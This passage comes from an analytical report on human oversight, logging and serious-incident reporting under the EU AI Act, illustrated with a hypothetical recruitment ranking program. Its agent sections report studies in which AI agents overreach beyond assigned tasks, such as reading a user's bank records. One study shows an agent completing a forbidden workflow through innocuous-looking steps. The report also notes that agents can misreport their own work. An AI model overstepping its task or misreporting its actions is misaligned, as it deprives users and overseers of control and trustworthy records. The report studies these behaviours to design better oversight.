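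A control group of 460 professionals chose without AI. Another 474 saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, while 477 saw grades from a "generic" model that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans less so. The researchers warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how much each characteristic contributed to a grade, and participants were free to disagree, so they had much of what Article 14(4) requires providers to make possible.

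Participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Those without AI favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, while participants using the generic model discriminated against women. Participants also discriminated against Italian applicants, and the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

However, the participants did not simply defer to the models. Even when a model gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a program's advice, rather than automation bias. This should worry employers, because a high override rate doesn't prove that oversight is good. Recruiters can overrule a program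 very often and still let its bias through if their overrides aren't aimed at the biased recommendations.

The experiment rewarded participants for picking good performers, not for being fair, which may have made them less watchful. But many recruiters work under similar incentives. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab (2025), also part of the Commission, concluded from the study that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

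Participants in an American experiment followed the AI much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen CVs for 16 occupations with simulated AI models, some of them racially biased. The trade publication HR Dive reports that people with no AI, or a neutral one, chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. With a moderately biased model, participants' choices matched its preferences. With a severely biased one, they were only slightly less biased than the model. *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on bias in language models, reports that they chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time.

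It is unclear why one group nearly copied the AI while the other largely ignored it. The explicit warning in the European experiment may partly explain the difference. But in both cases, a biased program led to biased human decisions.

Evidence from real recruiting is more encouraging. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, shows its recruiters a list of recommended candidates, which they can use or ignore before searching the CV database themselves. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. They divided women's chance of selection by men's, so a ratio of 1 means parity.

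| Candidates | Ratio of women's chance to men's |
|---|---|
| The program's top picks, where recruiters used the list | 0.710 |
| Those whom recruiters contacted from the list | 0.791 |
| Those whom the same recruiters found in their own later searches | 0.876 |
| Everyone contacted by recruiters who used the list | 0.854 |
| Everyone contacted by recruiters who ignored the list | 0.813 |

Recruiters thus reduced the bias in the program's list without removing it. Closer attention seems to have helped. Among the listed candidates, the ratio was 0.650 for those whose summary a recruiter only saw, 0.743 for those whose CV they opened, and 0.791 for those they contacted. A workflow that allows 18 seconds per applicant leaves little time for such attention.

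The comparison between recruiters who used the list and those who ignored it is weaker, because recruiters chose when to use it and may have skipped it for particular kinds of job. The ratio also measures only gender balance. Jobindex doesn't know which candidates the companies hired, so the study can't show whether the recruiters' choices were better in other respects.

### Effort, explanations and average performance

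The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if this took extra effort or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. An employer that makes a ranking harder to change than to accept should therefore expect reviewers to make fewer changes, including fewer correct ones.

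The size of the problem varies a lot. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares people from the US Military Academy with the general public, reports automation bias in fewer than 10% of cases in both groups. But it counted only people who switched to wrong advice, not those who missed a problem because the system raised no alert.

The older evidence that explanations help overseers catch errors is poor. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews studies which found that explanations did not help people make better use of predictions and could increase their trust in wrong ones. In one study, showing people how a model worked made them worse at spotting its errors.

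Newer results are more favourable. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness led to fairer decisions in an experiment on parole. In a large meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments, explanations were also associated with greater gains from AI assistance, measured against people working alone. If the AI is good, explanations will produce the same gain merely by persuading people to follow it more often, so this finding does not establish that they help people catch its errors.

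*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results, mostly from before generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.23. The update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), uses AI agents to find and code new papers, and covers only generative AI. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that allow a comparison with the better of people alone and AI alone, people with AI did worse by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

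Better AI has not eliminated the shortfall. If a program is more accurate than the recruiter who checks it, her involvement on average makes the result less accurate than the program's own. The experiments don't settle whether the law should require oversight, because they measure performance on a task, not respect for fundamental rights. They also vary widely, and most did not ask people specifically to oversee a system.

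Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work. The association is exploratory, but it suggests that it would be sensible for recruiters to assess the applications the ranking program handles badly instead of glancing at all of its results.

### People who approve an agent's actions

Many AI agents ask the user for permission before they act. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well this works with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

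Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the agent's overreach and let through 94.1% of the necessary actions. They were much more likely to allow overreach that looked harmless. Of 34 people, 30 allowed the agent to call the airport, which nobody had asked it to do, but only seven allowed it to announce publicly that the user was travelling.

Another group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved 67% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed each action individually. This is a reason for caution about overseeing agents mainly through rules, although a trained recruiter would presumably write better rules than these participants did in a few minutes.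 People in all the groups reported a high degree of control, so an employer can't take its recruiters' confidence as evidence that their oversight works.

A permission request can also lack the information a reviewer needs to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called "report.csv". The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, but the agent had filled the file with the raw invoices several steps earlier.

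In one experiment, 80 unpaid volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. With an ordinary approval prompt, they approved 55.0% of the forbidden actions. This fell to 32.5% when they saw the original instructions and a chronological log, and to 24.2% when the screen also connected the relevant steps and stated their combined effect. Between the ordinary prompt and this last screen, approval of legitimate actions also fell, from 91.7% to 85.8%, and the median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds.

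Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising that information is uncertain because the interval around the estimate includes no effect. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, both fuller screens led to seven wrong approvals out of 30.

Outside the laboratory, people may stop reviewing AI agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and found that inadequate user review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in one session. Prompts that didn't show an action's effects contributed to the problem in 31. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

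### When oversight lowers the number of errors

The only overseer error that Article 14 mentions is relying too much on the system. Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They warn that providers may respond with designs that encourage people to reject output too often. In hiring, the extra mistakes would harm the employer and the applicants whom the program had assessed correctly. In their view, the article's wording may reflect a deliberate preference for human error over machine control.

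In the vendor's test, the ranking program sorted 86.4% of applications correctly. At that rate, it makes 136 errors per 1,000 applications, leaving 18 suitable applicants outside the top fifth of the list and putting 118 unsuitable ones inside it. Suppose a recruiter reviews all 1,000 results. She would correct some of the 136 errors but also overturn some of the 864 correct results, creating new errors.

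The table uses these two rates from the experiments on agents because nobody has measured them for the invented program. A forbidden action that a participant blocked counts as an error caught, and a legitimate action that a participant blocked counts as a correct result overturned.

| Overseer | Errors caught | Correct results overturned | Old errors left | New errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
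| None | 0% | 0% | 136 | 0 | 136 |
| As in Yan, approving every action | 59.6% | 5.9% | 55 | 51 | 106 |
| As in Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 75 | 72 | 147 |
| As in Hossain and colleagues, most helpful screen | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 | 122 | 155 |

The overseer in the last row catches the most errors but also ends up with the highest total number of errors. She reviews far more correct results than wrong ones, so even a modest tendency to overturn correct results adds many errors. In the experiment, where half of the actions were forbidden, the same behaviour gave the best overall accuracy.

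The general rule is short. Let *e* be the program's error rate, *c* the share of errors the overseer catches and *w* the share of correct results she wrongly overturns. For each application, she removes *c* × *e* errors on average and adds *w* × (1 − *e*). Oversight therefore lowers the total only if

*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*), or equivalently *e* > *w* / (*c* + *w*).

For the overseer with Yan's rates, the threshold is 0.059 / (0.596 + 0.059), or about 9%, so she reduces the errors of a program that is wrong 13.6% of the time. If the vendor cut the program's error rate to 5%, she would raise the total from 50 errors per 1,000 to 76. With either pair of rates from Hossain and colleagues, the threshold is just under 16%. An overseer who reduces errors can therefore start adding to them when the vendor improves the program, even if her own rates stay the same.

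All errors count equally in the total, but some are worse than others. An unnecessary interview takes an hour of the employer's time, while a suitable applicant who never gets an interview may miss out on a job. If the rates in the last row apply equally to all applicants, the overseer raises the total from 136 to 155 but reduces the number of suitable applicants outside the top fifth from 18 to 16. An employer could reasonably accept that, since nearly all the new errors come from her moving unsuitable applicants up.

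Oversight helps much more where the program is weak. The program misses about 41 of every 100 suitable applicants with non-EU qualifications. The overseer in the last row would reduce this to about 18, and the one with Yan's rates to about 20. The recruiter can't tell in advance who is suitable, so she has to read all the applications from this group, and she will promote some unsuitable people too. Even so, reading these applications in full, as the vendor instructs, is a much better use of her time than checking every ranking.

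These rates would probably change in practice. Participants who meet a forbidden action every second or third time have good reason to stay alert. A recruiter who sees one error in seven results may catch a smaller share of the errors, but she may also overturn fewer correct results. An employer would have to measure both rates to know the net effect.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

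Green draws a broader conclusion from such evidence. He examined 41 policy documents on government algorithms, including laws and guidelines. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction. His argument has four steps.

Policies that require human oversight treat the use of algorithms in sensitive decisions as acceptable if a person has the final say. Wisconsin's Supreme Court followed this reasoning in 2016 when it let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion in sentencing.

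Green argues that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them. Police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. When American judges overrode risk scores, they often did so to detain people whom the program had recommended for release, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score.

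If overseers can't reliably catch an algorithm's errors, requiring human oversight gives false security. Officials and the public worry less about a flawed algorithm because someone is checking it, even though the checks don't fix it. Green recommends improving or abandoning an algorithm that needs frequent overrides.

Finally, leaders and vendors can praise an algorithm when it works and blame its operator when it fails. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed a sloppy investigation.

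The second step is the most open to dispute. The Jobindex recruiters made a biased list less biased, and the participants in Yan's experiment blocked more than half of the overreach. Both results are consistent with Green's claim that people can't provide *reliable* protection, but a safeguard that works part of the time may still be worth having if nobody mistakes it for a complete one.

The AI Act also partly addresses the third step, because it requires accuracy, data quality and risk management in addition to oversight. Green objected that the Commission's 2021 proposal, which already contained such requirements, didn't require anyone to test people and algorithms together before use. The final text still doesn't expressly require such testing.

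Laux and Ruschemeier identify a case where human involvement does loosen the Act's rules. The exception in Article 6(3) can cover systems that aren't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review, but it sets no standard for the reviewer. A reviewer with automation bias might defer to such a system, but the oversight duty would not apply because the system isn't classed as high-risk.

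The Act assigns blame better than Green's examples do. Its duties fall on the vendor and the employer, and Articles 14 and 26 give the recruiter none. Her employer can still discipline her for missing the Brazilian engineer.

Green also argues that even perfect oversight would not justify a system that is unjust when it works as intended, and might make such a system harder to oppose. This objection doesn't depend on evidence about how well overseers catch errors. It is an argument for prohibitions, such as the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work.

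### Testing and supporting the overseer

Green would keep human oversight, but he would require an agency to first justify in writing why it should use an algorithm and provide evidence that its form of oversight works. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. He points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. A private employer has no equivalent body, although it could give its test results to workers' representatives.

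Green suggests gathering evidence through experiments with laypeople, then with practitioners, and through continued monitoring once the system is in use. The vendor of the ranking program could do much of this before its first sale. A trial must include correct rankings as well as planted errors, and count how many correct ones the recruiter overturns, because a recruiter who rejected every ranking would catch all the errors.

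The sample must also be large enough. If recruiters find 12 of 20 misplaced applications, the estimate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 80%. If recruiters also overturned 5.9% of correct results, as participants did in Yan's experiment, oversight of the ranking program would be barely worthwhile at 40% and clearly useful at 80%.

Controlling when people see information can also help. Green cites evidence that people make better use of an algorithm if they form a preliminary judgment before seeing its suggestion. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) applies a related idea to AI-assisted social science, where researchers must approve certain choices before they can see the results. The paper argues that this kind of workflow can substantially reduce failures, though it did not observe how the reviewers made their decisions. Both are reasons for the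 vendor to hide an applicant's rank until the recruiter has read the application.

Another proposal, from Gaudeul and colleagues, is to move from relying on individual overseers to a system of oversight that monitors outcomes and reviews overrides. In their experiment, discrimination was visible only in the pattern across thousands of choices between pairs of applicants.

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that one decision is rarely enough to prove automation bias, so an authority would probably depend on experts who examine the working conditions and look for signs such as implausibly short review times. They also argue that, under Article 26, employers share the duty to counter the bias.

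Even with good records, people may disagree about what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a vendor that considers its program fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. Suppose ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men get interviews. The ratio is 75%, which fails the test, but interviewing one more woman would raise it to 100%, so an overseer could reasonably consider the original result fair. The overseer also can't treat the vendor's threshold as decisive, because EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed ratio.

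They propose that the harmonised standards refer to current research on automation bias, so that providers would have to keep up with it. The best method might be to test each oversight arrangement experimentally, but they doubt that lawmakers and standards bodies will want to impose the cost on every high-risk system. A checklist that psychologists have verified would be cheaper, but it would need to cover more than warnings, explanations and the freedom to override the system. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had all of those and still discriminated against women when the model did.

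## Automatic logs and monitoring after release

Logs are necessary for spotting implausibly short review times or a ranking that has begun to disadvantage one group. Each log entry describes a single event, such as the ranking of one application at 10:14 on 20 March, and the system creates it automatically, whether or not anything went wrong. Technical documentation, by contrast, is the same for every applicant, and an incident report describes a harm that a person has decided to report.

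### What a system must be able to record

Under Article 12 of the AI Act, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, the log has to cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may have undergone a substantial modification
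- helping the provider monitor the system after release
- helping the deployer monitor it in use.

For most systems, the Act doesn't list which events to log or which fields an entry needs, so the vendor of the ranking program has to work them out from these purposes. The *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that doesn't occur. Under this definition, it would also be an event if a recruiter didn't open an application that the instructions told her to read.

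Only remote biometric identification has a fixed minimum for log contents. The log must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. An investigator can use these fields to examine false matches but not missed matches, because the system doesn't have to keep the faces it failed to match. This is probably the right choice, since recording missed matches would mean storing the face of everyone who walks past the camera.

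Article 12 is a design requirement and doesn't expressly forbid a deployer to switch logging off. A vendor can address this by stating in the instructions for use, which the deployer must follow, that logging must stay on.

### How long companies keep logs

Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) must keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law can set a different period, and both articles mention data protection law in particular. Neither article specifies when the six months begin. The natural reading is that the period runs separately for each entry, starting when the system creates it. The technical documentation, by comparison, must be kept for ten years.

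Each company's duty covers only the logs under its control, a term the Act doesn't define. If the ranking program runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor holds most of the logs, and the employer may have only a record of what its recruiters did in its own applicant database. If the employer installs the program on its own computers, the vendor may have no logs. The contract should therefore state who keeps which logs, or each company may delete its own, thinking the other has a copy.

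An authority can obtain the logs under a provider's control by making a reasoned request (Article 21). Applicants have no such right under the AI Act, although the GDPR gives them access to their own personal data.

### From logs and complaints to findings

Article 72 requires the provider to actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as the system is in use, to check whether it still complies with the Act's requirements. The data can come from deployers or from other sources, such as applicants' complaints. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

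Suppose an update changes the ranking program, and for the next two months 15% of women reach the top fifth of its lists, compared with 23.3% of men. At one employer, 9 of 60 female applicants and 21 of 90 male applicants reach the top fifth in this period. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −4 to 21 percentage points, so the employer can't rule out chance. The vendor's 50 customers together have 3,000 female and 4,500 male applicants. If the percentages are the same, the interval narrows to between 6.6 and 10.1 points, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

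The provider's ability to combine figures from different customers is a good reason to make it responsible for monitoring, but it can only do this if it has the figures. Article 26(5) requires deployers to inform providers "where relevant", which is much weaker than a duty to send every log. A provider whose customers run the program on their own computers would need a contractual right to these data.

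A complaint often shows the vendor where to look. If a rejected applicant suspects that a career break counted against her, the vendor can compare all applicants who had a break with all those who didn't. If the vendor finds that the program no longer complies with the Act, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the program and to inform its customers.

The provider sets out its approach in a post-market monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan by 2 February 2026. The Digital Omnibus replaced that requirement with guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027. The guidance isn't binding, so providers can use their own format. A vendor that waits for the template will have only three months to write its plan before the rules for recruitment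 software start to apply.

### Monitoring under NIST and ISO/IEC 42001

MEASURE 2.4 of the NIST framework calls for organisations to monitor how a system and its components behave in production. Under MEASURE 3.3, they should also incorporate the problems and appeals that users and affected communities submit into the metrics they use to evaluate the system. MANAGE 4.1 calls for a monitoring plan that covers user feedback, appeals and overrides, incident response, recovery, changes to the system and its retirement. This list is longer than any list in Article 72, but none of the three outcomes expressly requires an automatic log.

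Under control A.6.2.6 of ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation defines and documents what the system's continued operation needs, including at least monitoring, repairs, updates and support. Under A.6.2.8, it decides in which phases of the system's life to enable event logs, and it must enable them at least while the system is in use. In this respect, the standard is stricter than Article 12, which requires only that the system be able to record logs. Annex B suggests recording the date and time of each use, the data on which the system operated and any output outside the intended range.

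| Question | AI Act | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it require automatic logs? | Yes, for high-risk systems | Not expressly | Yes, at least while the system is in use |
| Does it fix the fields? | Only for remote biometric identification | No | No, but guidance gives examples |
| Does it fix a retention period? | At least six months, subject to other law | No | No, the organisation decides |
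| Who monitors after release? | The provider, with information from deployers | Whoever the organisation assigns | The organisation that adopts the standard |

### The standards in preparation

Two standards are meant to fill in the fields that the Act leaves open. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and relates it to Article 12. The draft now covers only logging. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists transparency and human oversight as separate parts.

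ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1 were both still drafts when *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on them in June. ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached the final-draft stage, and CEN had submitted prEN 18229-1 to its members for comment on 28 May. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, lists the international text as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still describes the European version as a final draft. European publication is planned for 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for ISO/IEC 24970. If those dates hold, vendors will have about six months to adapt their software before December 2027.

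ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier draft, lists three kinds of trigger for a log entry: ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German technology association VDE, describes the required content as mainly error codes, severity levels, failed operations, retries and recovery steps, along with context such as timestamps and component identifiers. The draft doesn't prescribe a fixed data structure.

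These fields are suited to recording crashes. If a program ranks women too low, it produces no error code because every ranking ran without a technical failure. The draft lists detection of unwanted bias among its triggers, but this helps only if the vendor has built a monitor that looks for bias.

### An inquiry eight months later

Suppose the employer rejects an applicant on 20 March 2028, and on 20 November an authority starts to investigate why the program ranked women lower. The investigator would need roughly the following fields.

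| Field | What the investigator can find out |
|---|---|
| Time, vacancy and a code for each application | Which applicants competed with each other |
| Versions of the program and language model, and the employer's settings | Whether an update or a setting changed the ranking |
| Data that the program extracted from the CV, and passages it could not read | Whether it misread certain kinds of CV |
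| Score, rank and number of applicants | How large the gap was |
| Contribution of each factor to the score | Which factor lowered women's ranks |
| Applications the recruiter opened, time spent and changes made | Whether she widened or narrowed the gap |
| Final decision | Whether lower ranks cost women interviews |
| Sex, stored separately under the same code | Which groups to compare |

With all of these, the inquiry is fairly simple. The version numbers show that the gap appeared with an update on 1 March. The factor contributions show that the new version deducts points for breaks in employment, which are more common in the women's CVs. The investigator then has the vendor rerun the 7,500 rankings without the deduction. The share of women in the top fifth rises from 15% to 19%, while the share of men falls from 23.3% to 20.7%. The gap shrinks from 8.3 percentage points to 1.7, so the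 deduction accounts for about four-fifths of it.

The rerun is possible only if the vendor still has the version from March. The ten-year duty covers documents, not the model itself.

Vendors may well leave out the applicant's sex, because a fair program would not use it in ranking. The investigator would then have to guess it from first names. Sex is ordinary personal data under the GDPR, but ethnic origin is in the special categories, which are more strictly protected. Article 4a of the AI Act allows companies to process special-category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to recital 9 of the Digital Omnibus, this permission, once limited to providers of high-risk systems, now also covers their deployers, because a deployer's actions can cause bias too.

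The permission comes with a duty to delete the data once the company has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. A vendor that corrects an ethnic bias must therefore delete the data that a later investigator would need to repeat the comparison, so it should at least record the results first.

### What six months leaves of the evidence

Suppose the vendor deletes every log entry after exactly six months, and that in May it had replaced the part of the program that reads CVs, for unrelated reasons.

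| Date in 2028 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | An update starts deducting points for career breaks |
| 20 March | The program ranks the applicant low, and the employer rejects her |
| 10 May | Another update happens to remove the deduction |
| 20 September | The vendor deletes the applicant's entry |
| 20 November | The authority requests the logs, and the oldest remaining entry is from 20 May |

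The log entries from the ten weeks of faulty rankings no longer exist. In the remaining entries, women and men reach the top fifth at similar rates, so the program looks fair. The technical documentation may mention both updates, but it won't include their effect on women unless the vendor measured it. The Act's duty to preserve evidence doesn't help either, because it applies only after the provider has reported a serious incident.

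If the deduction had still been in place in November, the investigator could have found the gap and its cause in recent log entries. Short log retention therefore hinders investigations most when a fault was temporary, even though the people affected by the fault were no less harmed.

The vendor may not be entitled to delete the logs after six months, because that is only the minimum and the retention period must also be appropriate to the system's purpose. Discrimination in recruitment takes time to detect because each applicant sees only her own rejection. The CEN draft would make the period depend on the harm. If the harm is irreversible, the provider would have to keep logs until someone can identify and attribute it. Losing a job to another candidate is hard to reverse, and the draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm even if the victim is unaware of it. A vendor that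 compares women's and men's results every month could justify a shorter period than one that waits for complaints, because it can identify the harm sooner.

### The pull of data protection law

The GDPR, by contrast, limits what a company may log and how long it may keep the logs. Its data minimisation principle allows a company to process only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and its storage limitation principle allows the company to keep that data in identifiable form only as long as necessary. The fields in the example amount to a detailed file on each of 7,500 people, most of whom will never work for the employer and might reasonably want their data deleted. A leak would also do more damage if the logs went back five years.

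The AI Act itself gives companies a legal reason to keep the logs for the first six months. The reference to data protection law in Articles 19 and 26(6) could in theory permit earlier deletion, but the GDPR sets no fixed period that would override the six-month minimum. After that, companies have to justify further storage. Time limits for legal claims are one possible reason, but they can be short. In Germany, a rejected applicant normally has two months to claim compensation for discrimination, and employers commonly delete applications after about six months. The two-month limit doesn't apply to investigations by authorities.

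Companies can reduce the conflict by keeping less detail as time passes. For example, the vendor could keep complete entries for a year, then delete names and free text but keep the extracted factors, scores and versions under a code. The coded entries would still be personal data if anyone could link them back to an applicant, so the vendor would also need to set a date for deleting them. It could keep monthly counts by sex and program version for as long as it keeps the technical documentation. The investigator could confirm the gap from the March and April counts, but would need the coded entries to find out that career breaks caused it.

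A complaint should also stop routine deletion. The GDPR's right to erasure exempts data that a company needs for legal claims, so if the applicant complains in June, the employer can keep the relevant log entries and ask the vendor to do the same. Many applicants won't complain that early because they don't know what the program did.

### Records of AI agents

Logging becomes harder when the vendor sells a recruitment agent that reads applications, calls a language model, searches the web, sends emails and books interviews. If the agent makes 12 calls per application, a vacancy with 400 applicants would produce 4,800 calls to record. A computer can handle that many, but a plain list may not show how one call led to another.

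In Hossain and colleagues' example of a file of raw invoices, every log entry could be accurate, and an investigator would discover the violation only by tracing the file back to the step that filled it. Each entry therefore needs a code for the task, a reference to the step that triggered it and a record of where its data came from. It should also state whether a person or an automatic rule approved the action. Hossain and colleagues' experiment was inconclusive about whether connecting the steps helps reviewers more than a chronological log does. But those reviewers judged short tasks as they happened, and the connections probably matter more to someone who has to reconstruct 4,800 calls months later.

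Some of the records belong to other companies. The provider of the language model may have its own logs of the agent's requests, but Article 19 doesn't require it to keep them, because it isn't the provider of the high-risk system. Article 25(4) requires the vendor and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt from this requirement, unless they supply a general-purpose model. The agreement should specify which model version answers the vendor's requests and how long the supplier keeps its records.

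An investigator also can't rely on rerunning the agent. It may act differently when it receives the same application again, and a web page it consulted in March may have changed by November. The log would therefore have to contain the content the agent actually received, including emails and search results. This worsens the conflict with data minimisation, because the log would then hold information about people who never applied for the job.

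Agents can misreport their own work, so the software that carries out their calls should write the log instead. The ISO/IEC draft allows this because its definition of a logging component includes components that are separate from the AI system but linked to it.

The same draft acknowledges that developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and that this can change as the system interacts with other AI systems. For example, access to a new tool can change what an agent's logs need to include. If the vendor connects its agent to a service that checks references, it should decide what to record before the first check, because no one can add missing fields to past entries.

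## What counts as a serious incident

Logs can show that a program harmed people, but the provider has to report the harm to an authority only if it meets the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) of the AI Act. There must have been an incident or malfunction of an AI system, and it must have led, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
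- (b) serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- (c) infringement of EU-law obligations whose purpose is to protect fundamental rights
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act doesn't explain what makes harm "serious" or what an "incident" is. DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) reports broad industry criticism of these vague terms. The European Commission proposed clarifications in its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published on 26 September 2025, and invited comments until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

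The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but by early December the Commission did not appear to have published one. The draft still has blanks where further examples should go. It also lists machinery among the products covered by Article 73, but the European Union has since moved machinery to sectoral law, which must include corresponding rules by August 2028. Even a final version would not bind the courts.

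### Incidents and malfunctions

The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance. A malfunction occurs when a function doesn't work as intended or the system falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation. The Commission doesn't want a strict line between the two. Its examples, which could be either, include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour.

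This part of the definition is easy to meet. In the vendor's test, the ranking program left 18 suitable applicants per 1,000 applications outside the top fifth of its lists, and each of them could count as a misclassification. Whether an error is a serious incident therefore depends almost entirely on the other parts of the definition, which cover harm and causation.

Both descriptions depend on a departure from what the provider planned or promised, so they fit poorly when a system discriminates by design. If a vendor deliberately deducts points for career breaks and records this in the technical documentation, the program is working as intended. The vendor should not be able to avoid reporting a discriminatory rule by documenting it. The draft's examples of rights infringements include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by gender, with no requirement that the exclusion be a mistake.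 An authority would therefore probably accept the discriminatory result as the incident.

### Death or serious harm to health

For health, the Commission borrowed from its guidance on medical devices. Serious harm can include:

- a life-threatening illness or injury
- temporary or permanent impairment of a part or function of the body
- a condition that requires a hospital stay or prolongs one
- medical or surgical treatment to prevent a life-threatening condition or an impairment
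- a chronic disease, or a psychological disease that keeps someone from significant life activities
- harm to an unborn child, and birth defects.

One injured person is enough for a serious incident, and the harm need not last. A broken wrist that heals within two months could qualify as a temporary impairment. A rejected applicant's disappointment clearly wouldn't qualify, but severe depression could, although it would be hard to show that the ranking caused it. According to a footnote, seriousness generally depends on the scale, scope and monetary value of the harm, though monetary value seems to have little relevance to a severe injury.

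### Disruption of critical infrastructure

A disruption to critical infrastructure has to be both serious and irreversible to count as a serious incident. Critical infrastructure means the facilities, equipment, networks and systems needed to provide an essential service, such as electricity or drinking water.

The test for seriousness is fairly easy to meet. A disruption can qualify if it might create an imminent threat to life or physical safety, for example by seriously harming basic supplies. It can also qualify if it destroys key infrastructure or disrupts social and economic activities, and almost any large failure would do the latter.

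Irreversibility is much harder to establish. The draft's indicators include:

- physical infrastructure that operators must rebuild, or specialised equipment that they cannot readily replace
- contamination of water, soil or air
- loss of essential records, such as patient data or civil registries, that nobody can reliably reconstruct
- permanent loss of a rail junction, substation or similar node that would take years to repair or replace
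- loss of a satellite that would take years to replace.

If it is unclear in the first days whether the damage is permanent, the Commission expects an initial report before this is known.

### Infringement of fundamental rights

Point (c) matters most for recruitment. Unlike the other points, it doesn't contain the word "serious", so read literally, it covers any breach of an EU rule that protects a fundamental right. Under the Commission's draft, however, an infringement is reportable only if it significantly interferes with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and does so on a large scale.

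The draft gives three examples: a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

The Commission argues that Article 73 covers only serious incidents, so a threshold of seriousness must apply to the whole definition. Without one, authorities would receive reports that require no action or attention. Under a literal reading, even one wrong date of birth in an applicant's file could become a serious incident, because the GDPR protects a Charter right and requires companies to keep personal data accurate.

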